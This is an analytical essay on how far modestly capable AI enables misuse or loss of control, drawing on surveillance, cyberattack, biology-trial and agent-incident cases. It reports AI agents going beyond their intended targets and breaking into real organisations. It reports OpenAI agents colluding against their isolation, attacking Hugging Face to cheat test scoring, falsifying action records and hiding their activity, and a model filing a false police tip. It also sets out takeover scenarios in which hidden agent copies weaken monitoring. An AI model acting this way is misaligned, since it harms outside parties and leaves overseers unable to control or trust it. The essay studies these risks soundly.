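In February 2026 a disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance became public. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the American military and intelligence agencies, which used it for intelligence analysis, among other things. The Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of the model, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

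The company's chief executive set out the reasons in a public letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Although each record may reveal little, AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman replied that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that doing so would be illegal.

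Both statements can be true because, as Fortune (2026) noted, the two sides may mean different things by "surveillance". If the government buys location records legally and searches them with a model, a lawyer may see a lawful purchase where Amodei sees mass surveillance. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) likewise warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to surveil Americans. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep every lawful option open, but not that it ran such a programme.

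The courts have not resolved the question of surveillance, because their rulings on Anthropic concern the Pentagon's power to blacklist a supplier, not what it may do with purchased data. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei says it had never before given to an American company. In August a California judge called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the court to agree to do so.

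Anthropic's refusal also has limited practical effect. Claude was one of the most capable models available, but a much weaker one can sort and summarise records, and an agency can run an open-weight model without asking permission.

### The case for lawful use

Police and intelligence agencies have legitimate reasons to search large collections of messages. Investigators who seize a fraud gang's computers may have far more text than they can read, and a model can find the messages about money. Defenders of such searches can also argue that a filter protects privacy, since in the example no official reads the messages of the 979,220 people the model didn't flag. That is a gain if the state would otherwise have employed 12,500 people to read everything. If it could not have afforded them, most of the 20,780 people whose messages officials now read would have been left alone.

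A model's flags are more often right when investigators start with a small group of people they have good reason to examine. Suppose the group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are involved in a crime. With the same error rates, the model correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900, so 82% of its flags are right instead of under 4%. A rule that requires individual grounds for suspicion, such as a warrant requirement, therefore protects people outside the investigation and also makes an error-prone model much more reliable for investigators.

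Amodei proposes a contract that permits foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but excludes mass domestic surveillance. This protects a country's own residents from one supplier's model, but does not protect people abroad. The Pentagon relied on existing law, which does not rule out buying data. In 2023, Schneier called for a ban on mass spying and for strong privacy rules, but he had little hope because governments had done so little about mass surveillance. Epstein wants Massachusetts to pass a privacy law that would keep federal agencies from exploiting personal data, and the state's Senate had approved one by February 2026. Such laws can also exempt the most powerful users. Privacy International found that Britain's intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the rules on AI.

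Technical safeguards could raise the cost of a search. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how much data anyone can download at once and that AI companies watch for attempts to identify anonymous users. They doubt that the companies would detect many of these attempts, because each consists of ordinary tasks such as summarising a profile and ranking search results.

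## How far the argument extends to computer break-ins and biology

Phishing, scams and propaganda work on people, who often overlook mistakes. In a computer break-in or a laboratory experiment, one small mistake can make the whole attempt fail, so modest competence might be much less useful. Evidence from break-ins shows that modest competence is often enough against badly protected targets. In biology, the best experiment so far found no clear benefit from AI, though it could have missed a moderate one.

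Whether the weak part is the user's skill or the model differs from case to case. In the first case below, the attacker lacked skill but used commercial models. Other attackers have used old open-weight models. The biology experiment gave beginners the best models of mid-2025, which are old by now.

### 600 firewalls in five weeks

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS's investigators believe the attacker was one person or a small group with low to medium technical skill, probably after money, and with no known link to a state.

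The attacker got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login factor, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker then entered the internal networks of several organisations, copied complete databases of login details and targeted backup servers. Criminals often target backups before a ransomware attack, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. AWS doesn't report that any ransomware attack followed, so the extent of the harm to the victims is unknown.

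The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the campaign, write software and choose the next step inside a victim's network. AWS says so many different programs would normally point to a well-funded team of developers. The programs were crude and failed in unusual situations, but they worked well enough on poorly protected networks.

Better defences usually stopped the attacker, whose own notes record repeated failures. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. The notes describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected", and the attacker moved on to easier targets when faced with such defences. Unlike in the scam compounds, where people make up for the models' weaknesses, the model here made up for the attacker's limited skill, but only while everything went roughly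 as planned.

Low skill limits which targets an attacker can harm more than how many, because an attacker who can choose among many targets doesn't need to overcome good defences. Suppose one firewall in 200 has a password that is easy to guess. Someone who tries 120,000 firewalls will get into about 600 of them, but someone who wants to get into one particular company has only a 1 in 200 chance. Trying that company again hardly helps, because a password that withstood the first attempt will probably withstand the next, whereas failing at one company barely affects the chance of getting into another.

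AWS believes the campaign would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and ordinary software could try common passwords on many devices long before language models existed. AI probably contributed more to the later steps, where the attacker needed new programs and advice.

The case also came to light because the attacker left plans and stolen data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers may have escaped notice. Many unskilled people may also have asked the same models for help and never broken into anything, and they would not appear in a report like this one.

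### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026 three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about AI-driven attacks in its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they had seen "a marked rise" since September. The attackers used programs that let a language model carry out much of a break-in by itself. Developers designed these programs for security testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems. Criminals now combine them with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

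The officials stressed that none of the weaknesses was new, and that the programs did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The officials believe that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. Brundage and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2018, that AI would make existing attacks cheaper.

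Older models seem to be good enough for many of these attackers. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said the models were old, their safeguards were easy to overcome, and many attackers only needed to keep trying. Being able to retry easily therefore helps attackers get past a model's refusals as well as its failures.

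Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the organisation, gave the model very basic instructions and left it to work. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a weakness. An attacker with modest abilities can therefore sometimes succeed without searching the world for the easiest victim, if the chosen target is weak. Large institutions can be vulnerable too. According to Martin, one of the programs was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

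The size of the increase is hard to judge because neither article gives the number of attacks. AI-assisted attacks are also "noisy", meaning they produce a lot of detectable activity, so the NCSC may hear about a larger share of them than of quieter attacks. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that software makers were discovering far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation. Both reports can be right if some criminals merely switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The NCSC's statement is good evidence that attackers are using these tools more, but weaker evidence that total harm has risen. It concerns attacks that people ordered, not break-ins by AI agents acting unasked.

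Defenders also benefit when flaws are easier to find. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But a fix protects only those who install it, and one of the NCSC officials expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

### When the target is well defended

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no vulnerabilities planted by its designers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never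 did.

All three models came out between July and November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The two successful ones completed 23 runs between them, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168. In the persuasion experiments, a much larger model shifted readers' views only a few points more than a small one, whereas in these tests a newer model succeeded every time at something its predecessor could not do at all. The gap might have looked smaller if AISI had measured partial progress, but an attacker who gets halfway into a network may gain nothing.

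If every route into a network requires an ability that a weak model lacks, the model will fail however many times it tries. A weak model can therefore be useless against a well-protected network, even though it can do a great deal of damage across thousands of badly protected ones.

The simulation doesn't show that the newest models could break into any real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

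The result does show that how hard a target is to break into depends on the model attacking it. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. By then such models may well be modest compared with the best, but they would be able to break into the same network. A finding that modest models are harmless against good defences can therefore become outdated within a year or so, even if the defences don't get any worse.

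### Beginners in a laboratory

Many people fear that AI could help cause a biological catastrophe. By early 2025, models did very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a written test can't show whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

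*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biological questions were off.

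The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the experiment was harmless. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them make as many attempts as they wanted. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

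The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%).

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | not given here |
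| Estimate for a typical task, from all tasks combined | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. Its success rate was also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with 80% succeeding with models and 63% without. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, perhaps because the work was going badly. The researchers also compared the groups on several other tasks, so one significant result is not very surprising even if the models don't help.

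### Why a null result does not prove zero effect

Only nine people completed all three core tasks. If two more people with models had done so, that group would have had the higher success rate. The main result therefore rules out little. If we take the internet group's 6.6% as exact, the 95% interval is compatible with a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% for the group with models.

When the researchers chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and far fewer people succeeded. The researchers later calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

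Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate of the ratio on a typical task was 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the AI models help at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one fixed in advance. But the group with AI models also did better when the tasks were divided into 22 smaller steps, with a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

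*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. This is a fair reading if "large" means at least a tripling. Whether a smaller effect matters depends on how severe the harm is. If fraud and attempts to start an epidemic each succeeded 1.4 times as often, both would do 1.4 times as much harm, but the additional harm from epidemics could be far greater.

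### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Beginners might have failed because no written advice can replace practice at the bench, which builds what biologists call tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single language model, perhaps because a movement is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They used the participants' notebooks and chats to examine one part of the DNA task that required only planning at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as passing this step, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. The 12 people who completed the task were 41% of those with workable plans, about twice their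 share of the 56, so fewer people failed at the bench than the original analysis suggested.

The 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone else. People who worked out a correct plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed there even with a correct plan. Still, their analysis weakens the argument that beginners will fail however good the models become.

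It also shows why a person can't always correct a model's mistakes. A scam worker can tell when a suggested reply sounds wrong, but a beginner in biology often can't tell when a model recommends the wrong material. Someone with a few years of training might notice, and could then gain more from the same model, but the trial didn't test such people.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. But a better plan may still fail in the laboratory, and only a new trial can show how often such plans work.

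Anthropic has taken a more cautious view of later models than the trial alone would suggest. In its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A developer has to decide on safeguards for its newest model before anyone has run an eight-week trial on it, so its judgement can be reasonable even though it doesn't measure uplift.

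### When modest competence is enough

Four conditions explain much of the difference between the firewall campaign and the biology trial.

| Condition | Many badly protected networks | One well-protected network | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can choose easy targets | Yes | No | No |
| Failure is cheap | Yes | Only if nobody notices | No |
| Feedback is quick | Yes | Often | No |
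| The work needs no hands-on skill or special materials | Yes | Yes | No |

The freedom to choose targets best explains the firewall campaign. A beginner in a laboratory has no such freedom, because cells grow under the same conditions for everyone. A malicious person could switch from biology to a simpler form of violence, but that would not be the catastrophe people fear.

The firewall attacker lost little by failing, since they could leave a well-protected network and try the next. An attacker loses more if defenders notice the attempt and block them everywhere else. In a laboratory, a failed attempt uses up materials and days of work. Failure in the last stage of a romance scam is a similarly large setback.

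Quick feedback lets an attacker learn from many failures. An AI agent that needs 90 minutes per attempt could make almost 900 attempts in eight weeks, and many copies could work at once. Someone whose experiment takes a week can make eight attempts in that time. A computer also usually shows immediately whether a command has worked, whereas a failed experiment may not reveal which of many steps went wrong.

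Hands-on skill and materials are the hardest obstacles for software to remove. The trial made this part easier than it would be in reality, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and everything the participants needed. Hong and colleagues point out that future models might work with tools that automate laboratory work. If such tools became widely available, a beginner would need less skill but would still need the materials.

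These conditions are plausible but untested, since they come from comparing a few very different cases. The firewall attacker already had some technical skill, while the participants in the trial were beginners. AWS also described an attacker who had succeeded, whereas Hong and colleagues counted everyone who tried. If 77 beginners with AI had tried to break into computers and four had succeeded, the result might have looked just as unimpressive, but those four could still have done serious damage. A fair comparison would need a similar trial for break-ins, or at least an estimate of how many people try and fail, which quantitative models of cyber risk also need.

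## Whether loss of control needs more capability than misuse

In the cases of misuse so far, people gave AI systems part of a harmful job and did the rest themselves. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct a system or switch it off, probably takes a more capable system than most misuse does, because a system acting on its own has no such help. How much more capable depends on how well the system can check its own work, and on whether we compare harms of the same size.

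"Modestly capable" here mostly means less capable than a skilled human, because the AI system often fails at individual steps of a long task. Of the systems below that caused unintended harm in 2026, only Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly modest by the standards of the time.

### What a malicious person contributes

The essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, written before the release of GPT-4, argues that misuse will come before loss of control. It reasons that AI systems improve gradually, and that soon after one research group builds a new kind, everyone else has it too. Many people will therefore have a system nearly as capable as one that could escape human control before anyone has one that actually could, and some will use it to do harm. When the image generator Stable Diffusion became freely available, people promptly used it to make pornographic pictures of celebrities,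 though nobody seriously thought the program had plans of its own. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that loss of control becomes a problem mainly when people can no longer fully check what an AI system produces.

A malicious person supplies the plan as well as the bad intention, and can give the system only the parts it does well, as the scam gangs do. The person can also notice when a result is wrong and ask again, and has access to things that may be hard for a program to get, such as a bank account or a phone.

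During a security exercise in 2026, a configuration error gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access it wasn't supposed to have. According to a September 2026 assessment by Anthropic, the model needed a phone number to register an email address, and it tried to buy one but failed. A criminal would have used a phone. The model, which had none, was delayed but eventually registered an address without a number.

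### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model succeeds at each one 70% of the time. If a single failure ruins the task, the chance that the model finishes alone is

0.7^50 ≈ 0.000000018

or about once in 56 million tries.

Now suppose a person notices every failure and lets the model attempt each step up to five times. The model gets stuck on a step only if all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. The chance of finishing is then

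(1 − 0.3^5)^50 ≈ 0.89

The model is no better than before, but it now finishes 89% of the time. A successful run takes about 71 attempts. At two minutes each, checking them would take the person almost two and a half hours. That time matters little for a single break-in, but a great deal for a fraud that depends on thousands of attempts.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that failing once doesn't make another failure more likely. Real models often fail at the same thing every time. If the model always manages 35 of the steps and never the other 15, five attempts are no better than one, and the person has to do those 15 steps or give up. But dependence can help a model that works alone. If all its failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start, which happens in 30% of runs, it completes the task in the other 70% without help.

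The calculation also assumes that the person can undo every failure. In practice, some failures may be permanent, such as when an alarm goes off or a victim stops replying. If five of the 50 steps allow only one attempt, the model finishes 15% of the time even with a person's help, and if ten do, it finishes less than 3% of the time.

The most important assumption is that the person notices every failure. The next table shows what happens if some failures go unnoticed and ruin the task, again with up to five attempts per step.

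| Share of failures noticed | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 56 million |
| 50% | 1 in 16,500 |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 72% |
| All | 89% |

A person who notices only half the failures doesn't help much in a long task. This may have been true of the beginners in the biology trial.

### How agents can replace the person

The figures in the table are the same whoever does the checking, so if a model can recognise 90% of its own failures and try again, its chance of finishing alone rises from one in 56 million to 11%.

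An agent that is also better at each step needs a person even less. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of steps and notices 90% of its failures. Alone, it finishes 58% of the time. A person who caught every failure would raise this to almost 100%, less than double. With the first model, a person's help made finishing about 49 million times as likely. The person's advantage can therefore disappear quickly as agents improve, even if each improvement looks small.

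Agents can also help one another. If ten copies of the original model, each with a 70% success rate per step, share their results so that all can move on once one completes a step, they will finish the task 99.97% of the time. If they worked separately, the chance of any copy finishing would be about one in 5.6 million. The 99.97% figure assumes that the copies can tell which of them succeeded and that they fail independently. Copies of the same model may well make the same mistakes, which would make the benefit smaller.

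Because feedback is quick in computing, we should expect agents to work without people there first, and in laboratories much later. The security exercises fit this expectation. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each run, a single copy of the model worked alone for between about 10 and 34 hours. This is good evidence that leading models can keep going through many setbacks, but it is little evidence about weaker models.

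### Why the risk rises with capability

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an article from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives three reasons to expect more capable systems to be more dangerous. The first concerns misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers want. More capable models may do more of their reasoning in forms that people can't read, which would make them more likely to deceive their developers and work against them unnoticed.

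People will use capable systems more, check them less and give them more freedom. They are also better at gaining power. Capable systems might quietly sabotage a company's security or safety research, or escape its control. Even after escaping, a system would have to out-compete humans to take over, which would be hard however careless the company had been.

Redwood Research also gives rough risk estimates for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI systems that made AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5% for systems that made research ten times as fast, and 25% for systems that could do all the research themselves. These are one researcher's guesses, and the article calls them very uncertain. But in these estimates, risk rises much more steeply with capability than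 it does in phishing, where a weak model can be more profitable than a skilled human.

Only the last of the three reasons directly concerns what a system can do. People decide how much freedom a system has. Redwood Research expects them to give more freedom to more capable systems, since there is little point in giving important work to a system that does it badly. That is less true when the mistakes mostly harm others. A company may let a cheap agent fill in forms all over the web because a false form does the company little harm. Even a modestly capable system could then do a fair amount of unintended damage, though it could not take over.

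A more capable model also does not always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, training can apparently reduce reckless behaviour while models become more capable, so developers may be able to counteract the tendency described in the first of Redwood Research's reasons.

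### Comparing harms of the same size

Evidence that misuse comes first often compares small deliberate harms with an enormous accidental one. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) summarises a risk assessment that Anthropic published in February 2026. In some tests Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", while Anthropic judged the risk from the models' own actions to be low but not negligible. This seems to show that people could use these models dangerously before the models were dangerous on their own.

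But the two findings measure different things. The misuse included knowingly helping "in small ways" with efforts such as developing chemical weapons. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* defines sabotage risk as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, and leaves out cases where people's harmful intentions play a central part. A model can easily give a criminal a little help while being unable to cause a catastrophe, either alone or by helping a criminal.

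A fairer comparison sets deliberate and unintended harms of similar severity side by side.

| Severity | Deliberate | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| A false report to the police | Possible without any AI | Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2026 |
| Break-ins at real organisations | The firewall attacker, from January 2026 | Claude models, from January 2026, and OpenAI agents, July 2026 |
| Catastrophe | No known case | No known case |

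For a false report, deliberate harm clearly needs less AI capability, since a person with a web browser can file one without AI. For break-ins, both columns begin in the same month, so misuse had no long head start over unintended harm at this level of severity. The two kinds may still have needed different levels of capability. The firewall attacker chose easy targets, and it isn't clear how capable the attacker's models were. The Claude model that broke into outside systems in January was an early version of Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of its time.

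For catastrophes, we have only arguments. A commenter on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* imagines someone who tells every new AI system to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. A system given those instructions would surely become dangerous somewhat earlier than one given harmless instructions. More generally, a system that can do something unasked can also do it when ordered to, provided it obeys. Misuse should therefore never need more capability than unintended harm of the same size.

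Someone replying in the same discussion accepts this but expects the two dangers to appear very close together. That seems plausible for the largest harms. A person can correct a model's phishing email, but probably has little to add to a plan for defeating all of humanity. In the fifty-step example, that person would notice few of the failures. The argument that misuse comes first is therefore strongest for moderate harms and weakest for the catastrophe that people worried about loss of control have in mind.

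Dangers may also occur in a different order from the one in which they become possible. Developers use their best models before anyone else can, so a model may cause unintended harm inside a company before any outsider can misuse it. Few people want to destroy humanity, but an accident can happen without anyone wanting it. A model may also refuse a criminal's request and still do damage while carrying out an innocent one.

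### When misuse is only an order

Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and loss of control. A person who wants to do harm has to use an AI tool to do it but can simply tell an AI agent to do it, and what follows looks much the same as if the agent had started by itself. Ngo thinks whether someone gave the order may not be the most important thing about a threat.

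The defences overlap too. A company that monitors its users for crimes can use many of the same tools to monitor its AI agents. Finding a hidden trigger planted in a model is similar to finding a model that behaves well until it sees an opportunity. Ngo also points out that threats differ greatly depending on who is behind them. Open-weight models might help terrorists who want biological weapons, but a state can build its own models, and its intended victims might then need open ones for defence. Ngo would therefore group threats by the size of the "misaligned coalition" behind them, meaning a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. It often doesn't matter who in the group is in charge.

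Some criminals already work this way, as the attack on the Argentine healthcare organisation showed. Ngo is right that such an attack needs about as much capability as one an agent starts on its own, because the person provides a goal and a target but doesn't check the agent's work for errors.

The distinction still matters with weaker models, which are dangerous largely because people do more than give them orders. In the fifty-step example, someone who only gives the 70% model an order will almost certainly get nothing, but someone who checks every step will usually succeed.

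The distinction also matters for prevention. A company can close a criminal's account and the police can make an arrest, but neither helps if nobody told the AI system to cause harm. Another reply to the essay similarly argues that stopping AI systems from doing harm on command requires both systems that don't cause harm of their own accord and a separate way to keep bad instructions from reaching them. Company safety frameworks typically treat misuse and autonomy separately. Anthropic distinguishes models that act against a user's instructions for reasons of their own from models that comply with harmful requests, although its case studies include both.

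### A false tip from a modest model

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had the model invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

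Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models. The company doesn't publish their parameter counts, so it's unclear whether Haiku 4.5 has fewer than 30 billion. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* states that the web pages in the model's training data go up to February 2025, so it was not new.

The case is good evidence that unintended harm needs very little capability. Filling in a form takes a few steps, and the harm came from doing it on a real police site. A more capable model might have recognised that it shouldn't submit the form, so greater capability could reduce the risk of this kind of accident. But the model didn't resist anybody's control, and there is no sign that it had any aim beyond its task. An ordinary spam filter kept the tip from wasting an investigator's time.

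Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, or reached data it should not have been able to see. The company judged that these cases had minimal effects. One such case may be trivial, but AI companies run their models so often that rare mistakes can add up. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents like the four break-ins. If one run in a million ended in a false report, that many runs would produce about 481 false reports. The search found no other incidents as serious as the break-ins, but most of these runs probably had no internet access and so could not have caused one.

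### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident took place in the same month, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most seem to have been looking for information about the software that scored the test, so that they could trick it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the company.

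The models behind this attack were more than modestly capable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The agents' gains from working together resemble those in the example of the ten copies. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the others. Weaker agents might benefit from cooperation in the same way, but we can't tell from this incident whether they would have started to cooperate, or how far they would have got.

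The test's design probably made the attack more likely. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the web forum LessWrong noted that an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent given one of these programs could succeed only by cheating. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary work, although people set impossible tasks by accident there too.

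The incidents with Claude also came from tests of hacking skills, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in a separate set of tests by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In all of these cases, people had told the agents to break into something, and the agents went beyond the intended targets. The testers had therefore supplied the instruction to attack, which is one of the things a malicious person would supply. The incidents are much stronger evidence that agents will exceed their instructions than that they will attack people unprompted.

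### How close the agents came to escaping control

For several days OpenAI's agents did things the company had forbidden and didn't know about, so it had lost control of them in an everyday sense. But the agents didn't prevent OpenAI from stopping them. Activity fell as their runs ended, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, but those the investigators saw were small and obvious tests, and the agents focused mainly on the scoring software. Anthropic likewise found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond its task or tried to evade oversight.

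The evidence about OpenAI's agents has gaps. The investigators looked almost only at the period from 7 to 13 July, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. They also couldn't run experiments on the main model. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on other AI models to read it. The investigators might have missed a few agents with more ambitious aims.

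Another investigator, Cotra (2026), was much more alarmed, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In the earlier cases, single agents altered a test or looked up its answers. This time, more than a thousand agents cooperated on long projects and tried to hide what they had done. Cotra expects that by about February 2027 leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

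The 50% is a personal impression, and it mainly describes how the agents behaved, not how close they were to the abilities a takeover needs. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term, but thinks they easily could have. That is a reason to worry that the next incident might be harder to notice, but it isn't evidence that these agents could have stayed hidden from people looking for them.

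In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents would recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. The company would hand over more of its work to AI, and governments and armies would come to depend on its systems. So the agents would not need to be capable of seizing everything at the start. People would make up for the agents' weaknesses by continuing to supply computers, access and better models, much as a criminal does for a modest system, but without knowing what they were helping.

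## Which models and harms current safety thresholds cover

A capability threshold is meant to make developers add safeguards before an AI system does harm. Companies set such thresholds by testing what a model can do. Lawmakers have mostly relied instead on the amount of computing used to train the model, which is easier to measure. Both methods single out the most capable models, so they rarely cover the models behind the frauds and propaganda campaigns described so far.

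"Modestly capable" here means small or old. Safety thresholds can still cover such a model if training it took enough computing, but most such models fall below every threshold now in force.

### Limits on training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below this limit as posing a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, uses a limit of 10^26 operations, ten times as high. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents.

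Limits based on training compute are practical because a developer can calculate that compute before there is a model to test. But they are useful only if models trained with less compute are also less dangerous.

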